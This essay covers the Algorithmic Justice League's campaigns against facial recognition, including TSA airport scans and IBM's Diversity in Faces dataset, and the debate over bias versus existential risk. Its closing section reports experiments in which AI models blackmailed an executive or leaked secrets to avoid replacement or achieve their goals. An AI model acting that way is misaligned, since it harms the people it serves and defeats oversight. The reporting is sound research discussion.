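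However, in 2025 the IRS was still sending people who wanted an online account to ID.me, where they could take a selfie or choose a video call. The campaign had made a compulsory face scan optional, which helps people who know about the alternative and have time to use it.

### Influence in the White House

The Biden administration was more sympathetic to AJL. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles included protection against algorithmic discrimination, notice that a system is in use, and access to a human alternative, all of which AJL had sought. But OSTP heard from many groups, so it would be hard to trace any clause to one of them. OSTP's *Listening to the American People* describes panel discussions, public listening sessions, private meetings and a formal request for information.

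Buolamwini was among the experts who met President Biden in San Francisco in June 2023 to discuss AI. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued binding rules for federal agencies, and the administration promised that air travellers could continue to decline face scans without being delayed.

Little of this survived the change of president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and in April the budget office replaced its own rules but kept some requirements for testing and human oversight of "high-impact" AI. The Blueprint had never been binding. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) removed the directive on its use of facial recognition from its website without clarifying whether it still applied. The directive mattered to AJL's largest current campaign because DHS runs airport security.

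### Freedom Flyers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens air passengers, uses two kinds of facial recognition. Ordinary checkpoints use one-to-one matching, which compares a photograph of the traveller with the one on their identity document. Touchless ID, which members of the PreCheck trusted-traveller scheme can join, uses one-to-many matching, which compares the traveller's face with a gallery of government photographs of people due to fly from that airport that day.

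AJL launched its Freedom Flyers campaign in 2023 to tell air passengers they could refuse facial recognition and to ask them what happened when they tried. Passengers filled in a "TSA scorecard" on AJL's website, which AJL publicized through social media, email and newsletters. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed their responses.

They received 864 responses between 2023 and June 2, 2025. For the main analysis they kept 420, covering TSA checkpoints at 91 airports from March 1, 2024, when the agency considered the programme fully operational. They left out reports about border control and airline boarding gates. The bases of the percentages vary, because some questions applied only to some travellers:

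| What travellers reported | Number | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no sign about the right to opt out | 233 | 420 | 55.5% |
| Received no clear information about the programme | 311 | 420 | 74.0% |
| Asked to opt out | 237 | 411 | 57.7% |
| Succeeded in opting out, having asked | 195 | 237 | 82.3% |
| Did not ask because they did not know they could | 83 | 174 | 47.7% |
| Described negative treatment by officers | 130 | 192 | 67.7% |

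Only four of the 420 said an officer had asked aloud for their consent. Another 82 said the camera had scanned them before they could refuse, and 23 said officers had given them false information, sometimes telling them the scan was compulsory. At Seattle-Tacoma airport, an officer allegedly told a traveller who declined, "That's ridiculous, you must be stupid". Others opted out without trouble. In Las Vegas, a traveller who had learned about the right from AJL asked to opt out, and the officer checked the licence by hand.

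### What can a self-selected sample show?

The respondents chose to take part, and many heard about the survey from an organization that opposes the programme. A passenger who was insulted by an officer has more reason to fill in a scorecard than one who passed through without incident. More than half of the respondents asked to opt out, which is unlikely to be true of airline passengers in general. Of the 420 responses, 49 came from Boston, AJL's home city.

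The percentages therefore describe the respondents, not all passengers. The figure on treatment is based only on the 192 people who chose to describe how officers treated them, and the 130 who complained make up 31% of the full sample. But the survey may understate how many travellers don't know they can refuse, because people on AJL's mailing list are more likely than most to know their rights.

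The survey is much better evidence that failures occur than of how common they are. TSA promises every traveller that declining the photograph will not take longer or lose them their place in line. A few dozen credible accounts from different airports are enough to show that officers sometimes break that promise, even if most travellers never see it happen. Twenty-seven respondents described extra manual screening after they opted out, and one said it contributed to a missed flight. To find out how common this is, someone would need to question a random sample of passengers or watch a random sample of checkpoints.

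In *TSA's face scan is two programs*, van der Velde (2026) found a travellers' guide that credited DHS with the claim that officers verbally tell only 1% of passengers they can decline a face scan. The figure came from an advocacy group's survey, almost certainly AJL's, in which four of 420 people (about 1%) said an officer had told them.

Buolamwini and colleagues also compared responses from before and after March 2024. Reports of signs and clear information had become more common, though officers still hardly ever mentioned the right to refuse. TSA may have been responding to pressure from AJL, senators and others, or finishing its rollout.

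### The government's case, and its critics

DHS defended the programme in January 2025. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported that the department had tested the technology and that TSA posted signs describing the scans as optional. A May 2025 staff review from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gives some support to the claim that the technology is accurate. Buolamwini and colleagues quote its figures for the one-to-one software, which failed to match West African travellers with their own photographs 0.21% of the time, only 1.09 times the average rate. False match rates varied more, and the highest rate for any group was 5.36 times the lowest.

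At an ordinary checkpoint, a false match mainly helps an impostor who is carrying someone else's document. The difference in failed matches is about two extra failures per 10,000 checks. The kind of bias AJL's audits exposed is therefore a weaker objection here than it was to the products of 2017. Respondents also seem to have had other priorities, since 141 raised general privacy concerns and 39 mentioned bias or discrimination.

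But the board's staff also recommended that the scans remain voluntary and that TSA set up a way to collect and investigate complaints about them. TSA had identified only 97 such complaints between May 2023 and February 2024, but its complaint system had no category for facial recognition.

AJL also called for a halt to the scans to allow public debate, followed by an opt-in system if Congress approved one, with officers always checking children by eye. An opt-in rule would address the clearest problem in the scorecards, that a tired passenger facing an officer and a long queue may not feel free to refuse. It would probably also mean far fewer scans, and TSA would lose much of any time they save.

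### The airport programme in late 2026

Congress has considered a weaker remedy. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2023, would have barred TSA from using facial recognition without explicit permission from Congress, according to Papers, Please!'s *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025). The 2025 version would instead write the right to opt out into law and stop TSA from making the scans compulsory (EPIC, 2025). Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored this version, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, backed it along with the ACLU and Fight for the Future.

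A Senate committee was due to consider the bill on July 30, 2025, nine days after AJL published its report, but pulled it that morning. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said some members had questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). The airport executives' association (AAAE) told members in its *Airport Alert* (2025) that it had joined a broad coalition of aviation groups and technology providers in asking for a delay. Deseret News' *Congress cracks down on TSA facial recognition* (2025) cited a Politico report that TSA had apparently lobbied too.

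In September 2026, LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) still listed no action on the bill after its referral to the committee on May 8, 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The programme has kept growing. TSA used facial recognition at 16 airports in early 2023 and at more than 250 by May 2025, and it planned to expand to over 430. According to van der Velde, by November 2026 the ordinary checkpoint cameras were at hundreds of airports and Touchless ID was at 65. Liang (2026) reported in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* that TSA was also introducing biometric gates. At the end of November, Miller (2026) confirmed in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that travellers could still refuse a scan.

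AJL's warnings about data have fared better than its call for a halt. Cope and Ladun (2026) reported in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* that the DHS inspector general published a summary of an audit in September 2026, which had found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' privacy. The detailed findings are classified. Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that a contractor could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. AJL's report did not prompt the audit, which the inspector general had announced to a group of concerned senators in January 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025). But the audit supports the concerns of the 138 of AJL's 420 respondents who had worried about how TSA handled their data.

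## Should biased AI be repaired or refused, and does existential risk distract from it?

An audit that finds unequal error rates gives the company a reason to even them out. If the company succeeds, its software will recognize everyone equally well, including the people police already watch most closely. Some critics dislike biased software as much as AJL does but have asked whether that would be progress.

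### The case against inclusion

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organizer in Brooklyn, raised the objection six months before *Gender Shades* appeared. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) sympathized with Buolamwini over the white mask and supported AJL's goals "abstractly", but doubted that Black people would benefit from software that could reliably identify them. Hassein wants to abolish police and prisons, so police cameras mattered most to the argument. Baltimore's police had already used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the 2015 uprising over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody, and more accurate software could have identified more of them. Hassein suggested demanding a ban on police use and, in the meantime, developing glasses and other tricks that defeat the cameras.

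Hassein also hoped that Black people might gain "some temporary advantages" from staying hard for the software to read. They do gain an advantage when a camera fails to detect a face or a search misses someone in the database. But when NIST tested recognition software two years later, the largest racial differences were in false matches, which send police after the wrong person, as happened to Robert Williams. Unrepaired software may therefore expose Black people to wrongful arrest more than it hides them. This objection doesn't weaken Hassein's demand for a ban, because inaccurate software endangers bystanders and repairing it would help police track protesters.

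In December 2018 the technology scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum extended the criticism to the whole field of AI fairness. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that bias is a social problem that better code can't solve, and that adding women of colour to a face system's training data just makes them more "machine readable". They worried most that a company can admit to bias, promise to reduce it and present each improvement as a victory, while nobody asks whether it should be building the system at all.

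This describes some companies better than it describes AJL, which launched its Safe Face Pledge that same month and soon used its audit results to argue for a moratorium. But AJL couldn't control what companies did with its findings, and IBM soon gave the critics a good example.

### IBM's million faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a data set meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) cited *Gender Shades* among the evidence of bias and argued that sex, age and skin colour were not enough to capture how faces differ.

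They started with about 100 million pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept only those with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work on stated terms. Software then searched for faces and discarded any that were small, blurred or turned away from the camera, leaving about a million. For each one, IBM computed ten sets of measurements, including distances between facial features, symmetry, contrast, and estimates of age and sex.

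For skin colour, they used a formula called the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of the skin in the photograph, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is its yellowness. Someone with an L of 70 and a b of 15 scores about 53 degrees, which indicates light skin, while an L of 40 with the same b gives about −34 degrees, which indicates dark skin. Unlike the Fitzpatrick scale, this score doesn't require a dermatologist. But it depends on the photograph as well as the person. If shade lowers the first person's L to 55, the score drops to about 18 degrees.

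The collection was also less balanced than its name suggests. Merler and colleagues didn't select for diversity, so they expected the faces to resemble Flickr's users, and they acknowledged that the result was not fully balanced. They also wrote that their age-estimating model was "not likely to be fair". Using software to find the faces may have added further bias. In Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, Buolamwini said she had found that the detectors researchers used to gather face collections were especially likely to miss darker-skinned people and so leave them out of the data. IBM used a newer detector, which may have been better.

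In March 2019 NBC News reported where the pictures had come from. One showed a couple eating ice cream with their two toddlers. Jessamyn West, the Vermont librarian who took it, told CNN that she would have felt differently if someone had asked her first (carried by CBS News as *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*). West had chosen a licence for the picture, but the family in it had agreed to nothing. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that "family", "wedding" and "party" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photographs.

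IBM replied that the project was for research rather than commercial use, that only verified researchers could get the data, and that anyone could opt out, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). People had to email IBM to opt out, but the company gave them no way to check whether a picture was included, so they had to use a search tool that NBC had built. Ryan Merkley, the head of Creative Commons, said its licences were never designed to protect privacy. IBM may well have complied with copyright law, but a photographer's permission to copy a picture doesn't mean the person in it agreed to have their face measured.

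Illinois residents sued IBM and four other companies in 2020 under a state law on biometric data. The cases against IBM and the software company FaceFirst ended by agreement, as Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* recounts. Microsoft and Amazon won, largely because the relevant events hadn't happened mainly in Illinois. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. These outcomes leave open whether a company may measure strangers' faces to make its software fairer.

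Asking permission doesn't remove the problem either. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, describes contractors who offered Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta five-dollar Starbucks gift cards for scans of their faces. The essay uses the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's phrase "predatory inclusion" for programmes that include marginalized people on terms that hurt them.

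### What can an audit justify?

Buolamwini and Gebru took up several of these objections themselves. With Raji, Margaret Mitchell and two other researchers, they tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups in *Gender Shades*. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, then used their own test to show what can go wrong with audits. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst subgroups:

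| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Detecting the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Auditors had publicly criticized Microsoft and Amazon for their gender classifiers, and both companies had nearly closed the gap on that task, but their gaps in guessing age were enormous. Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, still had a large gap in gender classification. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies may fix only the task on which auditors have embarrassed them.

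The pattern fits that explanation, but three companies is a very small sample, and the age result has another possible cause. The celebrities' average age differed between subgroups, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men. Software that is less accurate for certain ages would show a gap between these subgroups even if skin colour had no effect.

Raji and colleagues also found that the aims of an audit can conflict. A balanced test set needs equal numbers of Black and white faces, but their source had far fewer Black faces, so each Black person's picture was more likely to be included. They put the difference at a factor of two, but their own counts of 29,613 images of Black people and 338,896 of white people imply a factor of about eleven. Naming companies can also make their products harder to test again. After the audits, IBM removed facial recognition from its public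 service and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall, though business customers might still be using both.

Software that assigns people a gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed, so an audit that rewards accuracy may legitimize a task nobody should be doing. Raji and colleagues concluded that audit results can justify halting a product but aren't enough on their own to justify using one. They therefore objected to bills that would have made passing an audit the condition for lifting a moratorium.

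That answers much of what Powles and Nissenbaum said, at least in principle. But a company can still advertise a good score, and a legislator who has heard for years that facial recognition is biased may think the problem is solved once the bias is gone.

### Which uses would AJL fix, and which would it stop?

AJL's record suggests that, as a rough rule, it works to repair software when failure hurts the person using it, and to stop software that others impose on people. It helped Olay audit its skin adviser and complained that speech recognition garbled Black speakers' words. Fixing either product helps the people who use it. By contrast, Buolamwini opposes weapons that choose their own targets, and AJL has sought to halt police use of face technology until laws govern it. AJL also objected to making people scan their faces to enter their homes or see their tax records, and it wants airports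 to stop scanning faces unless Congress approves an opt-in system.

The rule doesn't settle every case. Uber used face checks to confirm drivers' identities, and Raji and colleagues cite reports that the software locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. Better software would let those drivers return to work, and ending the checks would remove the risk of such lockouts. The better remedy depends on how much fraud the checks prevent and whether another kind of check would suffice.

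Buolamwini argues to the industry for both repair and refusal. In an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2024), she said that a company whose product works badly for women or people of colour is at a commercial disadvantage. The interviewer also quoted her book, in which she writes that "the choice to stop is a viable and necessary option". The business case for repair is likely to persuade more companies, but it doesn't help when the harmful use is the profitable one.

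### Generative AI and consent

Since 2023 Buolamwini has applied the same criticisms to generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound. WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation* reported that image generators often drew darker-skinned men when asked for drug dealers, terrorists or inmates. Buolamwini said there that she had first thought of AI as a mirror, but now saw "a kaleidoscope of distortion". Bloomberg's 2023 test of the image generator Stable Diffusion illustrates this distortion. About a third of American judges are women, but women appeared in only about 3% of the generator's pictures of judges.

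Buolamwini has been harsher about where the training data comes from. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reposted as AIPressRoom's *Joy Buolamwini*, she accused AI companies of "data colonialism" and said she expected them to take her book, poems, voice and dissertation. She had made a similar complaint in 2019, when she told Congress about Ever, a photo-storage app that trained facial recognition on its customers' private pictures. The US Federal Trade Commission later made the company delete the algorithms it had built from those pictures.

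*Gender Shades* also used people's photos without their permission to test face software. The photos were portraits that parliaments had published of their own members, which are much less private than a family's holiday photos. Buolamwini told IEEE Spectrum that when she was a student, data available online was "there for the taking", and that she had seen no examples of a better way.

Individual consent has limits even when companies ask for it. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), which introduces a conversation with Buolamwini, points out that one person's data can help a company make decisions about similar people. A woman who agrees to share her employment history can't consent for another woman whose application the resulting software rejects.

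IEEE Spectrum asked Buolamwini whether she wanted today's popular generative tools withdrawn. She didn't say yes, but pointed out that Facebook had deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over face data, and said that resistance and scrutiny can bring change. With its 2025 award to Megan Garcia, AJL extended its concerns to the harm chatbots do to their users, which better consent to training data would not prevent.

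### Buolamwini on existential risk

In May 2023 more than a hundred AI professors, along with company executives, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Buolamwini replied in *Unmasking AI* and in an essay drawn from it, *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, which *MIT Technology Review* published that October.

Buolamwini argues that software can kill without being superintelligent. A false match can bring armed police to someone's door, and a self-driving car can fail to detect a pedestrian. AI can also harm people slowly, by denying them healthcare, housing or work. She connects this slower harm with "structural violence", the sociologist Johan Galtung's term for harm that institutions cause by keeping people from what they need. She calls the people AI harms "the excoded", and told IEEE Spectrum that being excoded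 is the "x-risk" that concerns her.

Buolamwini writes that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She also questions AI companies' sincerity, since a company that truly feared its product might end humanity could decline to release it. She doesn't oppose preventing deadly AI and supports the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, but she rejects the further claim that AI is on the way to becoming sentient and destroying humankind.

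Some of the evidence for present harm is weaker than it sounds. In the panel discussion *AI Horizons*, Buolamwini cited a lawsuit over software that the insurer UnitedHealthcare used in deciding how long to pay for patients' care, and said the lawsuit alleged that the algorithm was wrong about 90% of the time. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the lawsuit, very few patients appeal. Those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the error rate across all decisions could be much lower, though it could still be high enough to hurt a great many sick people.

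### Gebru and DAIR

Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said she resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its director of research, Alex Hanna, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case to Buolamwini's in a 2023 essay for Scientific American, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through software that manages workers. They called these harms the real threat from AI, rather than the imagined end of humanity.

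Gebru goes further than Buolamwini in explaining why people talk about extinction. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any mental task, to a group of ideologies that they say descend from eugenics. Buolamwini's essay makes no such claim and is mainly about who is harmed and where the money goes.

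They also differ in what they would refuse. Buolamwini usually objects to particular uses, such as police searches or weapons. Gebru and Torres object to general-purpose systems themselves, because nobody can test a product for safety without knowing what it is for. They want engineers to build narrow tools instead. Gebru's position is close to that of people who want companies to stop building general-purpose systems because they fear human extinction, though she rejects their reasons.

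### Do the two concerns compete?

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people can take the risk of extinction seriously and talk about present harms too. The two concerns share some remedies. Independent testing before release, incident reports and a regulator able to withdraw a product would help against both a biased hiring tool and an AI agent that breaks into computers. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and her co-authors condemned the letter for hype but agreed with some of its recommendations, including a way to mark synthetic media.

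Other remedies address only one group's concerns. Banning a landlord's face scanner would protect tenants but wouldn't stop a model from escaping human control, and limiting the computing power used to train new models wouldn't help those tenants. The two groups may compete for legislators' time when they seek such remedies.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that existential risk distracts from biased AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants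 remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people can only worry about a fixed number of things. But Buolamwini was writing about resources and legislation, and it is harder for a committee to schedule two bills than for a person to worry about two problems. *AI and the falling sky*, a peer-reviewed ethics paper, also argues that existential risk diverts attention, though it doesn't measure this effect. It adds that technology leaders have conflicts of interest when they lead the debate.

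President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed both concerns, requiring safety reports on the most powerful models and directing agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. In February 2025, however, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. That is close to the diversion Buolamwini described, though the government justified the change with near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and crime as well as more distant ones.

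### Is the danger still hypothetical?

Experiments since 2023 have made it harder to call the argument about losing control of AI hypothetical, at least in its early steps. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models ordinary business goals and access to email in simulated companies. When the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal was to do harm, models from every developer sometimes did it, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets to a competitor. Telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour rarer but didn't eliminate it.

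The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and the victims were fictional, so the experiments don't show how often models would behave this way in real use. Blackmail in a simulation is also far from human extinction, which remains a prediction.

Still, Buolamwini's 2023 essay contrasted real harms with hypothetical "sentient" systems, and these results fit neither category. A person can worry that a model might blackmail someone to complete a task without thinking the model is sentient. In *AI Horizons*, Mitchell, who largely agrees with Buolamwini, said it was a misunderstanding to imagine existential risk arriving suddenly at some future point, because there are "paths leading up to that point".
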